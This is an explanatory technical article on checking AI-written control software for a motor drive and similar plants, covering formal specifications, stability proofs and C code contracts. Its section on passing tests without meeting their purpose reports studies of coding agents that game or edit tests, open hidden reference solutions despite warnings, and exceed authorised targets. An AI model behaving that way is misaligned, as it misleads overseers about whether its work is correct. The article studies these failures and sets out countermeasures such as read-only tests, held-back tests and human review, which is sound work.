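A formula can be precise and still be wrong, and Kim and colleagues traced one such case in their simulated plants. Agents4PLC, one of the workflows they tested, has a language model write both the control program and the formal properties that the program must satisfy. A verifier then checks the program against those properties.

The task was to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. The task description defined an input, X22, that turns true when the receiver has received the workpiece, but the model took it to mean that the receiver was ready. Its program therefore waited for X22 before opening the gripper, and its properties required the same order.

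The program passed its checks. The verifier had no model of the plant and let every input take any value, so it considered cases where X22 turned true while the gripper was still closed. That could never happen in the simulated plant. The program waited for the workpiece to arrive before releasing it, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of three conditions.

This was one case, and the researchers did not measure how common such cases are. Eleven of the 100 Agents4PLC programs passed all their formal checks, and those eleven succeeded in 37 of 40 test cases. The three failures match the three conditions of the gripper task. The verified programs may have done well because their tasks were easier.

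Suppose a motor drive's current sensor gives 20 mV per amp, but the agent assumes 40 mV. The code then reads 50 A as 25 A and trips the drive only after the transistors have failed. If the agent also writes the test, it will probably simulate the sensor at 40 mV per amp, and the test will pass. A tester who works from the sensor's data sheet would catch the mistake.

How independent the tests are depends on what the test writer works from. A second agent that reads the first agent's code and comments may inherit its assumptions. Even if it sees neither, two copies of the same model may misread an ambiguous signal name in the same way. A person who knows the machine should at least confirm what each signal means and what makes it change.

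### Language models as translators of requirements

Few control engineers have training in temporal logic, so several research groups have used language models to translate ordinary requirements into formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models given a few examples in the prompt, without special training, had perfect or nearly perfect scores on most requirements. The formulas were in a related notation that describes the order of events rather than measured values and clock times. The models did best when a sentence had a clear trigger and response. No model had trouble with one requirement that the researchers had rated as hard, but two others caused persistent errors.

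Those scores count a requirement as solved if any of a few attempts is right. An engineer with no reference answer would still have to work out which attempt to keep.

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, tested a longer chain on nine aerospace control systems from Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, turned each requirement into a readable specification and then into assertions, which are conditions that must hold at given points in the code. A verifier then tried to prove or refute them. The results were correct for 46.5% of requirements, about the same as with an established NASA tool, but with fewer false alarms. The figure partly reflects the verifier's limits, because some requirements were too complex for it to settle. The models also sometimes misinterpreted a requirement, and the researchers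 concluded that people still need to monitor the process.

The model also received the C code along with each requirement, because it needed the code to find the right variable names. But a model that has seen the code may write assertions that fit what the code does rather than what the requirement means. Replacing the code with a list of signals, their units and their meanings would reduce that risk.

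*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) shows how translating a requirement into a formula can lose part of it. The paper's formulas for dialysis machines describe only the machine's current state, so a rule that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on a single moment. The motor drive's weaker formula loses much the same thing. The paper warns that a translation can pass some of the automatic checks and still miss part of the intended meaning.

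Often the text never stated the intended meaning. Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, attribute many failures of AI-written robot controllers to prompts that leave out units, timing limits or interface details. The models fill these gaps with assumptions that may not fit the hardware. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes an agent that clarifies requirements interactively before it writes a formula in signal temporal logic. For the motor drive, such an agent could usefully ask whether "cut" means "switch off" or "keep off".

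An engineer can check a translation without reading the formula by drawing a few recordings, including one like the table above, deciding which should pass, and comparing those decisions with the formula's results.

### Passing a test without meeting its purpose

Once tests exist, an agent can revise its code until they pass. Tripathi and colleagues built such a loop for a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting anything. GPT-5.2 passed the whole test suite on its first attempt in two of five runs, and by its fifth attempt in all five. The loop stops as soon as the tests pass, so it works only if the tests check for what the engineer intended.

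Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents prioritize passing a test over following the written description. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the description. In one task, the correct answer was 2 and the altered test expected 3. The models were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so every pass violated the instructions. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects and 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems.

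Newer models still game tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on ImpossibleBench, and each gamed between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On another benchmark of test gaming, the same models did so at most 2% of the time. The rate evidently varies too much with the setting for a single figure to describe a model.

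In 89 tasks, Roth and colleagues also left reference solutions and tests where agents could find them, and recorded whether the agents opened them. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. That is not clearly misconduct, since engineers often read the tests in a project. After a general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts, the rate was still 15.9%, but it fell to zero when the instructions named the forbidden folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 59.8% of tasks after the general warning and in 16.3% even when the instructions named the folder. Instructions can't always be that specific, because the person who writes them seldom knows every shortcut in advance.

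Developers' own figures are lower, but they measure different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers attempts during training to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task. In coding tasks, such attempts earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts, whether rewarded or not, occurred in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes across all the models compared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. That test measures whether an agent stays within its authorised target, not whether it games the tests it is allowed to run.

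Models seem to game harder tasks more often. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found that some that almost never gamed standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A low rate of gaming on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when writing a motor controller with strict timing limits.

The best-supported countermeasure is to limit the agent's access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and restored normal performance, though some models still fitted their code to particular test cases. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1% on the short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger projects. On those projects, letting the agent stop and ask a person for help lowered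 GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Holding back some tests helps catch code that fits only the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be wider for larger programs, and in the worst case a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The paper treats the whole gap as gaming, but part of it must come from honest attempts whose features did not work together, and an engineer needs to find both kinds of failure.

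For the motor drive, the visible tests might cover an over-current, a stale reading and a change of speed separately. The hidden tests could combine them, for instance with an over-current during a change of speed. Hidden tests become less useful if the agent learns the result after every attempt, because it can gradually fit its code to them. The final decision therefore needs cases that have given the agent no feedback.

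Changes to the tests also need review. If an agent raises the time limit in the over-current test from 40 to 70 µs, a failing drive may pass, and the edit is easy to overlook among hundreds of lines of new code. A person should approve such changes separately from the code, with the reason written down. A language model can help find them but should not make the final decision. The models Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of gaming on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects, partly because they accepted plausible excuses.

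The protections can go out of date. Anthropic found that around half of its training tasks for computer use encouraged cheating or made it possible. Staff had tested the tasks beforehand, but with older models that could not find some of the loopholes.

### Missing and wrong requirements

When a test in ImpossibleBench had a false expected value, the agents often wrote code to match it, so the error spread from the test into the program. Wrong requirements are not rare, even when specialists write them. Kim and colleagues revised 18 of their 100 task descriptions after practitioners reviewed them.

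Every later check misses such errors because it compares the drive with its requirements. Suppose someone fits a new motor with an inductance of 50 µH. The current now rises twice as fast, reaching 44.2 A 40 µs after it passes 25 A. The drive switches off within the required 40 µs, but the current has already destroyed its transistors. A mathematical proof that the code meets the 40 µs limit would still be valid. If the requirements state that the limit assumes an inductance of at least 100 µH, whoever changes the motor could notice the problem.

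A missing requirement is harder to find, because there is nothing to review. If the hazard analysis for a hoist omits a falling load, the requirements won't include a brake and the tests won't check for one. When the drive detects an over-current, it turns off every transistor within 40 µs and keeps them off, and the load drops. More tests of the same requirements would only confirm that the transistors reliably turn off and stay off.

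## Checking that the control law is stable

Once the requirements are written down, an engineer can examine the control law separately from the code that implements it, starting with whether it is stable. A stable loop returns to its target after a small disturbance. In an unstable loop, the corrections make the error grow, usually as a widening oscillation, until the output reaches its limit or something breaks.

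### Why good test runs are weak evidence

A control law can track its target well in a few runs and still be unstable, or close to it. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei and Ali (2026) had coding agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 design control laws for simulated plants, from vehicle convoys to a walking humanoid. A minority of attempts matched the scores of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. But laws that qualified on score alone usually failed when the researchers perturbed the plant's physics.

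Each simulation run covers one starting point, one version of the plant and a limited time. Suppose an oscillation in the motor drive starts at 0.01 A and grows by 1.2% per control period. After 5 ms it is still below 0.04 A and could pass for sensor noise, but it reaches 10 A in just under 30 ms. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) passes or fails a design partly on its output in the last second of a simulation. The paper calls this feasibility screening rather than formal safety verification.

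Automated search can make the problem worse. *GenControl* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for power electronics in which a language model proposes the structure of a control law, an optimiser tunes its constants, and simulated performance guides the next proposal. If the performance score gives too little weight to robustness, such a search will tend to favour fast, aggressive laws with little margin for error.

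### Phase margin and delay

Engineers measure that margin by considering how the loop responds to an oscillating error. The correction that comes back round the loop is larger than the error at low frequencies and smaller at high frequencies. The two are equal at the crossover frequency, f.

The correction also lags behind the error, by an amount measured in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle. A correction that lags by 180° pushes in the same direction as the error and sustains it. The phase margin is how much more the correction could lag at the crossover frequency before reaching 180°.

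A cycle lasts 1/f seconds, so a delay uses up phase margin in proportion to the frequency:

lost phase in degrees = 360 × f × delay

If the motor drive has its crossover at 1 kHz, one 50 µs control period costs 360 × 1,000 × 0.00005 = 18°.

The simplest law for the drive applies 0.625 V for every amp of error, which puts the crossover at 1 kHz. At that frequency, the winding adds 90° of lag because its current builds up gradually when the voltage changes. The code needs one period to compute and apply a command, which adds 18°. Holding each voltage for a whole period acts as another half-period delay and adds 9°. Subtracting these lags from 180° leaves a phase margin of 63°.

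| Extra delay | Phase margin | Time for an oscillation to shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63° | 0.2 ms |
| 1 period | 45° | 0.6 ms |
| 2 periods | 27° | 1.6 ms |
| 3 periods | 9° | 7 ms |
| 4 periods | −9° | It grows by 1.2% per period |

An agent can add one period of delay with a small edit, for example by computing each command from the current measured in the previous period. The drive would then overshoot a 10 A target by 2.9 A but still settle within the required 1 ms, so the test would pass even though the phase margin had fallen from 63° to 45°. The phase margin calculation is only as accurate as the delay figure it uses, which has to come from an analysis of the code's timing.

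### How a law that is stable on paper can fail

Phase margin is calculated as if the loop were linear, with twice the error always producing twice the correction. But a real output saturates, meaning it cannot go beyond a certain limit. The motor drive, for example, cannot apply more than its 24 V supply.

Saturation causes the most trouble when the control law includes a term for accumulated error. Suppose the drive has such a term with a gain of 400 V per amp-second, which reduces the phase margin by only about 6°. After an over-current, the transistors stay off for 100 ms. If the target is 5 A and the code keeps adding up the error during that time, the term reaches 400 × 5 × 0.1 = 200 V.

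When the output comes back on, the control law therefore commands far more than the supply can provide. With the motor at rest, the current passes 25 A after 104 µs and the drive trips again, as it will at every restart. This fault is called integrator wind-up, and the usual remedy is to stop accumulating error while the output is off or at its limit.

Quantisation, the rounding of values to fixed steps, causes a failure that is harder to notice. In each period, the integral term should add 0.02 V for every amp of error. If the code stores the total in steps of 10 mV and drops any fraction, an error below 0.5 A adds nothing, so the term never corrects it, even though its purpose is to remove small, lasting errors. In other loops, rounding can keep the output oscillating between two steps.

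The plant's parameters may also differ from those used in the design. Fitting the 50 µH motor described earlier doubles the crossover frequency to about 2 kHz, so each period of delay removes 36° of phase margin. The original drive would still have 35° of margin with this motor. One extra period of delay would reduce that to −1°, and the current would oscillate. The loop is stable with either change alone, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

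Designers therefore check the worst combinations of parameters as well as the expected values. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a language model proposes changes to a controller, and each change must pass simulated safety checks, including one for worst-case performance with uncertain parameters, before it reaches the hardware.

### A Lyapunov certificate, step by step

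A Lyapunov function gives stronger evidence because it covers every starting point in a region. It assigns each state of the system a number V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, roughly like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If V always falls, the system cannot keep oscillating or drift away. A Lyapunov certificate is such a function together with a proof that it meets these conditions.

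The motor drive with its simplest law makes a small example. Its state needs two numbers:

- d is the current's deviation from its target, in amps.
- w is the change in current that the command already computed will cause during the coming period.

The second number is necessary because of the delay. Without it, the present state would not determine the next one.

The first step is to linearise the system, which means replacing any curved relationships with straight lines that match them near the target. The drive's equations are already linear as long as the output stays within its limits. In 50 µs, one volt changes the current by 0.5 A, so a law of 0.625 V per amp corrects 0.3125 A for every amp of deviation:

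next d = d + w

next w = −0.3125 × d

The coefficients of these equations form the closed-loop matrix A, which turns the present state into the next one:

A = [ 1, 1 ; −0.3125, 0 ]

Here a semicolon separates the rows.

The next step is to find the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which the system's basic patterns of motion grow or shrink each period. Complex eigenvalues represent oscillation. The system is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1 (lies inside the unit circle). For this matrix, the eigenvalues solve λ² − λ + 0.3125 = 0, which gives 0.5 ± 0.25i. Their magnitude is 0.56, so the drive is stable and any oscillation shrinks by 44% each period.

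To obtain the Lyapunov function, the engineer chooses a matrix Q and solves this equation for P:

AᵀPA − P = −Q

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If x is the state, the function is V = xᵀPx, and the equation makes V fall by exactly xᵀQx in each period. The simplest choice of Q is the identity matrix, for which the fall is d² + w². The solution is then:

P = [ 2.90, 2.21 ; 2.21, 3.90 ]

V = 2.90d² + 4.42dw + 3.90w²

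V must be positive for every state except the target. For a two-by-two matrix, this requires the top-left entry and the determinant to be positive. Here they are 2.90 and 6.43. The next table shows how the drive behaves when it starts from a deviation of 10 A.

| Time | d (A) | w (A) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | 10.00 | 0.00 | 290 |
| 50 µs | 10.00 | −3.13 | 190 |
| 100 µs | 6.88 | −3.13 | 80 |
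| 150 µs | 3.75 | −2.15 | 23 |
| 200 µs | 1.60 | −1.17 | 4.5 |
| 250 µs | 0.43 | −0.50 | 0.6 |

In the first period, V falls by 100 even though the deviation does not change. This is because the middle term of V is negative when the pending command opposes the deviation, so V reflects a correction that has not yet taken effect.

P also gives a region where the linear result holds, which eigenvalues alone would not. The law reaches the 24 V limit when the deviation is 38.4 A. The largest region bounded by a constant value of V that avoids this limit is V ≤ 2,430. A drive that starts inside this region cannot leave, because V only falls. With no command pending, the drive can start up to 29 A from its target and still be inside. This falls to about 14 A if the motor is turning and its own voltage takes up half the supply.

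### A certificate for a controller found by a language model

*Lyapunov Stability Analysis of a Generated UAV Controller* (Carr, Martínez-García and colleagues, *Electronics*, 2026) examines a drone controller produced by a search driven by a language model. In such searches, the model produces meaningful variations of a program (*Code Evolution for Control*, 2026). The controller tracked its route well, but the researchers note that low tracking error does not necessarily demonstrate stability.

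They linearised the closed loop numerically around hover. The general method is to nudge each part of the state slightly, run the controller and the plant model for one step, and record the effect. This works even if nobody can write the generated law as a neat formula. But the state must include everything the code remembers between periods, such as accumulated errors and filter values, or the resulting matrix will be wrong.

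The eigenvalues lay inside the unit circle, and the Lyapunov equation gave a valid P, so in the linear model the generated controller is stable near hover. The result is local because the matrix describes only small departures from hover. A slight tilt barely affects lift, but at 45° the same thrust provides only 71% as much, so the drone begins to fall, which the linear model does not predict. The rotors may also reach their limits in a hard manoeuvre.

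Carr and colleagues calculated V along tracking logs to connect the certificate with actual manoeuvres, and compared the generated controller with three conventional designs. These values help compare behaviour, but they do not extend the proof. A log covers only the states the drone visited, and V can rise even in a stable loop when the target moves.

Certifying stability over a wider region usually requires a function that can't be found by solving a single matrix equation. Finding such a function is hard, but checking one is much easier, so a language model can propose candidates. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model propose certificates for 105 systems, and for some of them the control law as well. Solvers then searched for a state that violated each condition. When the solvers could not decide whether a condition held, the model wrote a proof for Lean, a program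 that checks every step.

This produced complete certificates for 81 systems, compared with 63 when the model had one attempt and no feedback. The researchers also tested each candidate on sample states to reject bad ones quickly, but they did not count passing as evidence of stability. Whether a certificate is valid depends on the exact conditions it must meet. Five earlier tools had certified 19 of the systems under their own, sometimes looser, conditions, and only 11 of those certificates passed a strict recheck.

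An alternative is to compute the control law and its certificate together. In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models turn written requirements into a mathematical problem whose solution is a control law with a guaranteed limit on how strongly disturbances can affect the plant.

### When the controller switches between modes

Many controllers have separate laws for starting, running and stopping. Each law can be stable while switching between them is not. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y, and two modes:

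- In mode 1, next x = 0.5x + 2y and next y = 0.5y.
- In mode 2, next x = 0.5x and next y = 2x + 0.5y.

All the eigenvalues are 0.5, so the errors die out if the system stays in either mode. But each mode can enlarge an error briefly before shrinking it. If the system starts at x = 1, y = 0 and alternates between the modes, beginning with mode 2, x reaches 4.25 after two periods and 19 after four.

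*Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (Tan, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) shows how to rule this out with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The most direct method is to find one Lyapunov function that decreases in every mode, which makes the system stable however it switches. If each mode needs its own function, the number of conditions grows with the square of the number of modes, which makes proofs by hand error-prone. Checking the proof by computer also catches numerical errors. In a cruise-control example, the researchers had to correct Lyapunov functions that a numerical method had generated.

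KeYmaera X can prove safety limits as well as stability. A simplified version of the motor drive, with no computing delay, shows the method. The model repeats two steps any number of times:

1. If the current is at most 27 A, the controller chooses any voltage from −24 to 24 V. Otherwise it applies −24 V.
2. The current changes at a rate of voltage divided by inductance, for at most 50 µs.

The claim is that a current that starts at or below 39 A never exceeds 39 A. The proof needs an invariant, a fact that remains true after every pass through the steps. Here the invariant is that the current is at most 39 A. If the current is at most 27 A, it can rise by no more than 12 A before the next decision, so it stays within the limit. If the current is above 27 A, it falls. Each pass therefore preserves the limit, so the current never exceeds 39 A however many times the steps repeat.

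The proof is useful for AI-written code because it holds for any law that obeys the 27 A rule, including one that an agent has not yet written. It also works with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a threshold of 39 − 24T/L, where T is the control period and L is the inductance. For a 50 µH motor, the threshold drops to 15 A.

Such proofs used to require a specialist. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write them for five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear plant's cooling system. GPT-5 solved all five, with at most eight runs and $24 of model calls for each, while KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none. One of the proofs had taken a human expert three days. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, a mistake by GPT-5 can waste time but cannot produce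 a false proof. A person still needs to review the model of the plant and the claim about it.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) found little analysis of the stability of systems in which a language model itself triggers mode changes during operation.

### Proofs about multirotor attitude control

Jasim and Veres (2023), in *Verification framework for control theory of aircraft*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a control law for a multirotor drone's attitude (its orientation in the air). The proof uses the full nonlinear equations of rotation, unlike the hover analysis. It shows that a Lyapunov function always decreases and that the attitude error tends to zero, despite gusts and an imperfectly known airframe.

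The result depends on the disturbing torque and the error in the drone's estimated inertia (its resistance to being turned) staying below stated limits. For rotation about a single axis, the limit on inertia error rules out an estimate more than twice the true value. A drone that drops a heavy payload but keeps its old estimate could exceed that limit. The equations describe a controller that acts continuously, so they contain no control period. Jasim and Veres leave the software and the effects of quantisation to separate proofs.

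An attitude controller also relies on an estimate of which way is up. In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) checked the mathematics of one such estimator, designed for a humanoid robot. They proved that its error always settles either at zero or at a value where the estimate is exactly upside down. A reader who saw only the word "converges" could easily assume that the error always goes to zero.

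### From the law to the code and the machine

All these methods analyse equations, but the code may compute something else. If an agent reverses the sign of the error in the motor drive, the true eigenvalues become 1.25 and −0.25, and the deviation soon grows by 25% every period. An analysis of the intended formula would still give eigenvalues of magnitude 0.56, which indicates stability. Linearising the compiled controller instead would expose the reversed sign, but not a delay that arises only when interrupts compete on the real chip.

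In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measured how well a proof matched existing code that steers a self-driving vehicle along a planned path. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove properties of a simplified model, then ran the real controller on 163 simulated driving tasks and checked whether it met the model's conditions.

With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the vehicle met the conditions and reached its target point in 83.9% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator and 77.3% in a more detailed one. Whenever it met the conditions, it reached the target. The proof does not cover the remaining stretches. The same checks could run on the vehicle itself, and a method called ModelPlex can derive them from a proof.

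*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) connects the proofs directly, combining one about a car's Java controller with a KeYmaera X proof about how the car moves. This closes the gap between the control law and the source code, but the equations of motion remain an assumption.

Those equations can omit something important. The motor drive's model, for example, treats the load as rigid, but a real shaft twists slightly and can resonate. If an outer speed loop crosses over near the resonance, the extra lag can make the loop oscillate even though every calculation was correct. An engineer can check for this on the real machine by adding a small sine wave to the speed target, varying its frequency, and comparing the measured response with the model's.

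## Proving properties of the code

A stability analysis does not show whether the code computes the control law correctly. Four methods can check this without running the program, and the stronger ones take more effort.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | Nothing beyond the code | The code avoids certain error-prone constructs |
| Abstract interpretation | The ranges of the inputs | Certain run-time errors cannot occur |
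| Bounded model checking | A condition and a number of steps | No input breaks the condition within that many steps |
| Deductive proof | A contract for each function | The function meets its contract for every permitted input |

### A clamp that hides an overflow

Many small processors handle whole numbers faster than fractions. Control code for them often uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a quantity as a whole number of small units, such as milliamps. The motor drive's simplest law applies 0.625 V for every amp of error, or 0.625 mV per milliamp. A coding agent might write it in C like this:

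```c
int32_t voltage_command(int32_t e)      /* e in mA, result in mV */
{
    int32_t v = e * 62500 / 100000;
    if (v > 24000)  return 24000;
    if (v < -24000) return -24000;
    return v;
}
```

Multiplying by 62,500 and dividing by 100,000 is equivalent to multiplying by 0.625. (Real code would usually scale by a power of two, which is faster.) The next two lines clamp the result, keeping it within the 24 V supply.

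An `int32_t` variable holds whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The product goes beyond that range when the error exceeds about 34.36 A. C does not define what happens then, but on most processors the number wraps around to the other end of the range.

| Error (mA) | Correct command (mV) | Actual command (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | −6,250 | −6,250 |
| −34,359 | −21,474 | −21,474 |
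| −34,360 | −21,475 | +21,474 |
| −40,000 | −24,000 | +17,949 |

If the current is 20 A and the operator orders a full reversal to −20 A, the error is −40 A. The drive then applies almost 18 V in the wrong direction, and 28 µs later the current passes the 25 A trip level. The clamp does not help because the wrapped result is within its limits. A test that reverses the current from 15 A to −15 A would pass.

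### Coding rules

The MISRA C guidelines restrict C to a safer subset. Some are mandatory, others allow justified exceptions, and the rest are advisory. Tools such as Cppcheck search source code for violations.

Such a tool would probably accept the function above, because nothing about its form is unusual. MISRA C does tell programmers to minimise run-time errors, but simple pattern matching cannot check that. The rules would help with a common but mistaken repair, which stores the product in a 64-bit variable:

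```c
int64_t p = e * 62500;
```

C still multiplies in 32 bits and widens the result only afterwards, so p receives the wrapped number. A MISRA rule forbids assigning the result of a calculation directly to a wider type.

Code can violate a coding rule without being faulty. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues ran Cppcheck on two existing control modules from Scania trucks. It reported 12 violations, ten of them against rules that require a justification for any departure. They also proved that both modules do what their contracts require.

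The study also adds 17 rules of its own about how modules may interact, covering properties that AI-generated code had violated in earlier work. One rule lets a module call only the outside functions that its interface lists. Without it, a function could satisfy its contract and still call a routine it should not, such as one that clears the motor drive's fault signal.

### Abstract interpretation

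Abstract interpretation analyses a program using ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose the drive's sensor can read between −60 and 60 A and the target stays between −20 and 20 A. The error is then between −80,000 and 80,000 mA, and the product is between −5 billion and 5 billion. A 32-bit integer can't hold that range, so the analysis raises an alarm. Eva, part of the open-source C analysis platform Frama-C, works this way.

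If the input ranges are right, the ranges the tool computes include every value that can occur. If the tool then raises no alarm, this proves, as ordinary testing cannot, that the errors it looks for, such as overflows, divisions by zero and reads outside an array, cannot happen.

Static analysis can raise false alarms. Suppose the code subtracts the measured current from the target and stops if the difference exceeds 30 A in either direction. Later it repeats the subtraction on the same two values and multiplies the result by 62,500. The earlier check rules out overflow, but a simple analysis keeps a separate range for each variable and doesn't track that the two differences are equal, so it raises an alarm anyway.

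The method also misses wrong results that cause no run-time error. If the agent had typed 6,250 instead of 62,500, the drive would respond ten times too weakly, but there would be no alarm because nothing would overflow.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker looks for an input that breaks a given condition within a given number of steps. It turns the code and the condition into one logical formula and uses a solver to search for such an input. For the drive, the condition might be that the command never has the opposite sign to the error. The checker would find a case such as e = −40,000, which the engineer can replay as a test.

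The limit on steps matters when code keeps a value from one control period to the next. Suppose the drive adds up the error in a 32-bit total, and a loose wire keeps the error at 20 A. The total overflows after 107,374 periods, or about 5.4 seconds. A checker limited to 1,000 periods covers only the first 50 ms and misses the overflow. Checking more steps can quickly become too slow, and formal verification ran out of time on most of Kim and colleagues' PLC tasks.

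Model checking is well suited to faults that depend on the order of events. The checker can let the current loop interrupt the slower code at every possible point, so it would find the mismatched pair of current targets. But this works only if the engineer includes the interrupt in the analysis.

### Deductive proof against a contract

A deductive proof covers every permitted input, and it can cover any number of steps. Someone first has to write a contract, a formal statement of what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. Frama-C reads contracts from comments in a notation called ACSL:

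```c
/*@ requires -80000 <= e <= 80000;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \result == \max(-24000, \min(24000, e * 62500 / 100000));
*/
```

- The `requires` line limits the inputs. Whoever calls the function must respect it.
- The `assigns` line guarantees that the function changes nothing in the rest of the program's memory.
- The `ensures` line gives the result, which is the scaled error clamped to 24 V in either direction.

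The multiplication in the contract looks the same as the one in the code, but ACSL uses mathematical integers, which have no largest value. The contract therefore describes the right answer even where the code overflows.

A component of Frama-C called WP works backwards from the `ensures` line along each path through the function. For each path, it calculates what must be true at the start for the guarantee to hold at the end. The resulting statements are proof obligations, which WP passes to automatic solvers. WP also has an option that adds an obligation for every operation that could cause a run-time error. For the multiplication, it is:

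for every e from −80,000 to 80,000: −2,147,483,648 ≤ 62,500 × e ≤ 2,147,483,647

This is false when e is −40,000, so the proof fails and the engineer looks for the cause. A failed proof does not always mean a bug, because solvers also fail on true statements that are too hard for them to prove.

The repair is to widen the error before multiplying:

```c
int32_t v = (int32_t)((int64_t)e * 62500 / 100000);
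```

The product is now at most 5 billion in magnitude, far below the 64-bit limit. After the division it is at most 50,000, which fits in 32 bits, so the solvers can prove every obligation.

Without the run-time option, WP assumes that signed arithmetic never overflows, so it can prove the full contract for the original, faulty function with only a warning.

The running total needs an invariant, such as the total staying within fixed limits before and after every update. The proof succeeds only if the code enforces those limits, and it then holds however long a wire stays loose. SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada, uses the same kind of proof, but its contracts are part of the language.

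### Contracts that prove too little

Suppose the agent also writes the contract, and its `ensures` line is weaker:

```c
ensures -24000 <= \result <= 24000;
```

WP would prove this safety rule for the repaired function. It would also prove it for a function that always returns zero, so that the motor never moves, and for one with the sign reversed, which would make the drive unstable.

A contract can also omit a requirement about memory. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a function that adds two stored numbers and writes the sum to an address the caller chooses. An existing AI tool wrote a contract for it, and Frama-C proved every obligation. But if the caller chooses the address of the second number, the function computes 3 + 5 as 6. It first copies the 3 to that address, overwriting the 5, and then adds 3 and 3. The contract should have required the two memory areas to be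 separate.

Some proofs succeed because their assumptions are impossible to satisfy. If someone swaps the signs and writes `requires 80000 <= e <= -80000`, no value of the error `e` meets the requirement. Every proof obligation is then vacuously true, meaning that it holds whatever the code does.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from mathematics in which researchers gave a language model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the claim for the proof checker Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the false claim became provable.

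Frama-C can run "smoke tests" that try to prove something false from the requirements. If one succeeds, the requirements contradict each other. A simpler check that works with any tool is to break the code on purpose, for instance by reversing a sign, and confirm that the proof fails.

### How language models have changed the cost

Contracts take far longer to write than to check. Amilon and colleagues needed about two person-weeks for each Scania module. One, which warns the driver when steering fluid is low, has 88 lines of C but needed 271 lines of specification. WP proved its 80 obligations in 8 seconds. WP took 15 seconds to prove 86 obligations for the other module, which blocks a gearbox when the engine might overspeed.

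The researchers based the contracts on Scania's requirement documents, which keeps the requirements separate from the code. In a preliminary trial, two language models wrote their own versions of the modules, and these passed every check. However, the modules are easy to verify because each runs from start to finish every 10 ms, with no interrupts to consider and no open-ended loops.

Other tools have a language model write the contract from existing code. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) tested this on 604 C programs. Using Google's Gemini 3, it produced usable contracts for 98% of the programs, and WP fully proved 96% of those contracts. *AutoFraming*, by the same researchers, focuses on which memory a function may change and which areas must not overlap. It identified both correctly for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems, compared with about a third for the best earlier method.

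These proofs are about source code and mainly show that the contract matches what the code already does. AutoACSL also adds requirements that rule out run-time errors. For the faulty function in the motor drive, a natural requirement would be that the error stays between −34,359 and 34,359 mA. The proof would then succeed despite the bug. Only checking the code that calls the function would show that a full reversal breaks the requirement.

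AutoICE, a research system from late 2025, generates C code and its contract together from a requirement in ordinary language. This avoids copying bugs from existing code into the contract, but a misread requirement can put the same error in both.

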